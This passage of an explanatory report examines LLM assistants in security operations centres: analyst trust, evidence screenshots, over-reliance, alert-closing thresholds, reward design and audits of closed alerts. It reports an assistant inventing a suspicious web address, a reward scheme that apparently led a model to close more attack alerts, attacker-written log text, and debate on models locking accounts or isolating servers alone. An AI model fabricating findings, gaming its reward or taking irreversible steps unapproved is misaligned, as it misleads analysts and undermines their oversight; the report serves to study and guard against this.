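| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

These analysts made 36 changes to the assistant's verdicts, so they clearly did not approve everything it wrote. Thirty-four of the changes made the verdict less alarming, and the analysts never overturned a verdict of "harmless". Much of this was reasonable. Of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as harmless, 15 concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at this university often use the service, which the assistant had no way of knowing. Their use of it makes a harmless explanation likely, but doesn't prove that a particular connection is harmless.

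All 38 "harmless" verdicts may have been right, but nobody outside the SOC rechecked them, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have noticed a missed attack. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant, and may have kept the difficult ones for themselves.

Seeing the evidence for themselves helped persuade analysts to use the assistant. In its first four weeks, they tried it on only three alerts. They did not trust its written accounts of search results, because a model can make these up, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search. The researchers then had the search software, not the model, attach a screenshot of each result. By the last four weeks, the analysts were using the assistant for about 48 per cent of the SOC's tickets. The researchers also made other improvements during that time, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

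A screenshot proves that a search returned a certain result, but the search may have been too narrow, and the model may still misread the result or add to it. In one draft, the assistant named a suspicious web address that wasn't in the alert or any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

Analysts who used the assistant most estimated that it saved them 30 to 50 per cent of their time. They also came to depend on it, and one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

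SOC staff elsewhere worry about this kind of dependence. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks. One manager said that after a tool has worked well for a while, people start skipping reviews because it is easier, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check a model's output. These are the opinions of people who know the work rather than measured error rates.

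Most of those interviewed wanted models to err on the side of false alarms. When attacks are rare, this adds many false alarms for each extra attack caught. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example becomes more cautious, so that its sensitivity rises from 95 to 99 per cent and its specificity falls from 99 to 95 per cent. It would catch 0.4 more real alerts a day but escalate about 509 alerts instead of 109. Analysts who had ten minutes for each alert would now have about two, and could easily miss the extra attacks by reading too quickly.

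### The evidence needed to close an alert

The strength of evidence needed to close an alert depends on how much it costs to investigate a false alarm and to miss a real attack. Suppose investigating an alert takes $10 of an analyst's time, and investigating a real attack avoids an average loss of $100,000. Closing an alert is then cheaper only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000.

An average alert in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, so it should stay open until evidence makes an attack at least ten times less likely. The classifier's verdict of "harmless" is strong enough evidence, since only about 1 in 20,000 of the alerts it closes are real. A search that finds nothing doesn't justify closing an alert if such searches are as uninformative as they were in ALERT-BENCH. Escalating an alert requires far less evidence, because investigating escalated alerts is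 worth the money even though most turn out to be harmless.

Under this rule, an alert that is still unclear after a reasonable search should go to an analyst. AIDA's Judge requires proof of an attack before escalating, which is too strict for such alerts unless the SOC has no time left to investigate them.

Developers can get this balance wrong without noticing. Canale trained the small model further with a reward of 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for passing it to an analyst. For an attack, the model lost 1 point for closing the alert and gained half a point for passing it on. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p points on average and passing it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40 per cent. The scheme rewards closing an alert that has a one in three chance of being an attack, even though it penalises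 closing attacks.

After this training, the model closed 43 to 86 per cent of attack alerts of types it had not seen, up from 36 per cent. Canale suspects the reward caused the increase but could not confirm it.

### Records in view

An analyst needs the underlying records to apply a strict standard. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, based on 50 real security incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details. Attackers can also write text into logs, so a harmless explanation found there is weak evidence until something outside the attacker's control confirms it.

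*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) presents a checklist for SOC reports, based on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. The checklist calls for the supporting data and a description of the investigation detailed enough for someone else to review. For a closed alert, that description should list every search and its time range, including searches that found nothing. A second analyst could then see, for example, that the search covered a three-minute period on one mail server, and judge whether that was enough.

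### Approval before irreversible steps

Some tools also respond to attacks, for instance by locking an account or cutting a machine off from the network. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about letting a model do this alone. One analyst thought delay was the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. A manager worried that a model might isolate a critical server and disrupt the business.

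In Canale's simulation, automatic responses contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, but the median rose to 28.7 minutes and analysts reviewed 76 alerts a day instead of 6. Two of the 16 automatic actions a day affected harmless activity.

Both interviewees can be right, because their examples differ in how easily someone can undo the damage. A SOC could reasonably let a model lock an ordinary account for an hour while an analyst investigates the alert. Wiping a computer destroys evidence as well as data, and shutting down a hospital's server can harm patients before anyone restores it. Those steps should wait for a person who has seen the records. The SOC will probably have to set this boundary itself, since the AI Act's oversight duties are unlikely to apply to an ordinary triage tool.

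### Audits aimed at closed alerts

A SOC that reviews only its escalated alerts will find false alarms but never missed attacks. Random checks of closed alerts find few missed attacks, so auditors should begin with the closures most likely to be wrong. In ALERT-BENCH, about 18 per cent of the alerts closed after an empty search were attacks, compared with about 9 per cent of the other closed alerts. Auditors should also do extra checks on alerts from new or rarely triggered rules and on those involving administrators' accounts.

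Closed alerts should remain linked to the accounts and machines they concern. If a later alert involves the same account, software can reopen the earlier ones and show them together. An analyst who dismissed several weak signs one at a time may judge them differently as a group.

A SOC can measure how many attacks it misses by staging harmless ones and counting how many of the resulting alerts stay open. If 95 of 100 do, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably within about four or five percentage points of 95 per cent. Canale recommends running such tests every night. The tests need to include attacks that nobody used when writing the rules or instructing the model. Canale's own system kept open 88 per cent of alerts from familiar types of attack but only 17 per cent from unfamiliar ones, and a test limited to familiar types would have shown only the first figure.
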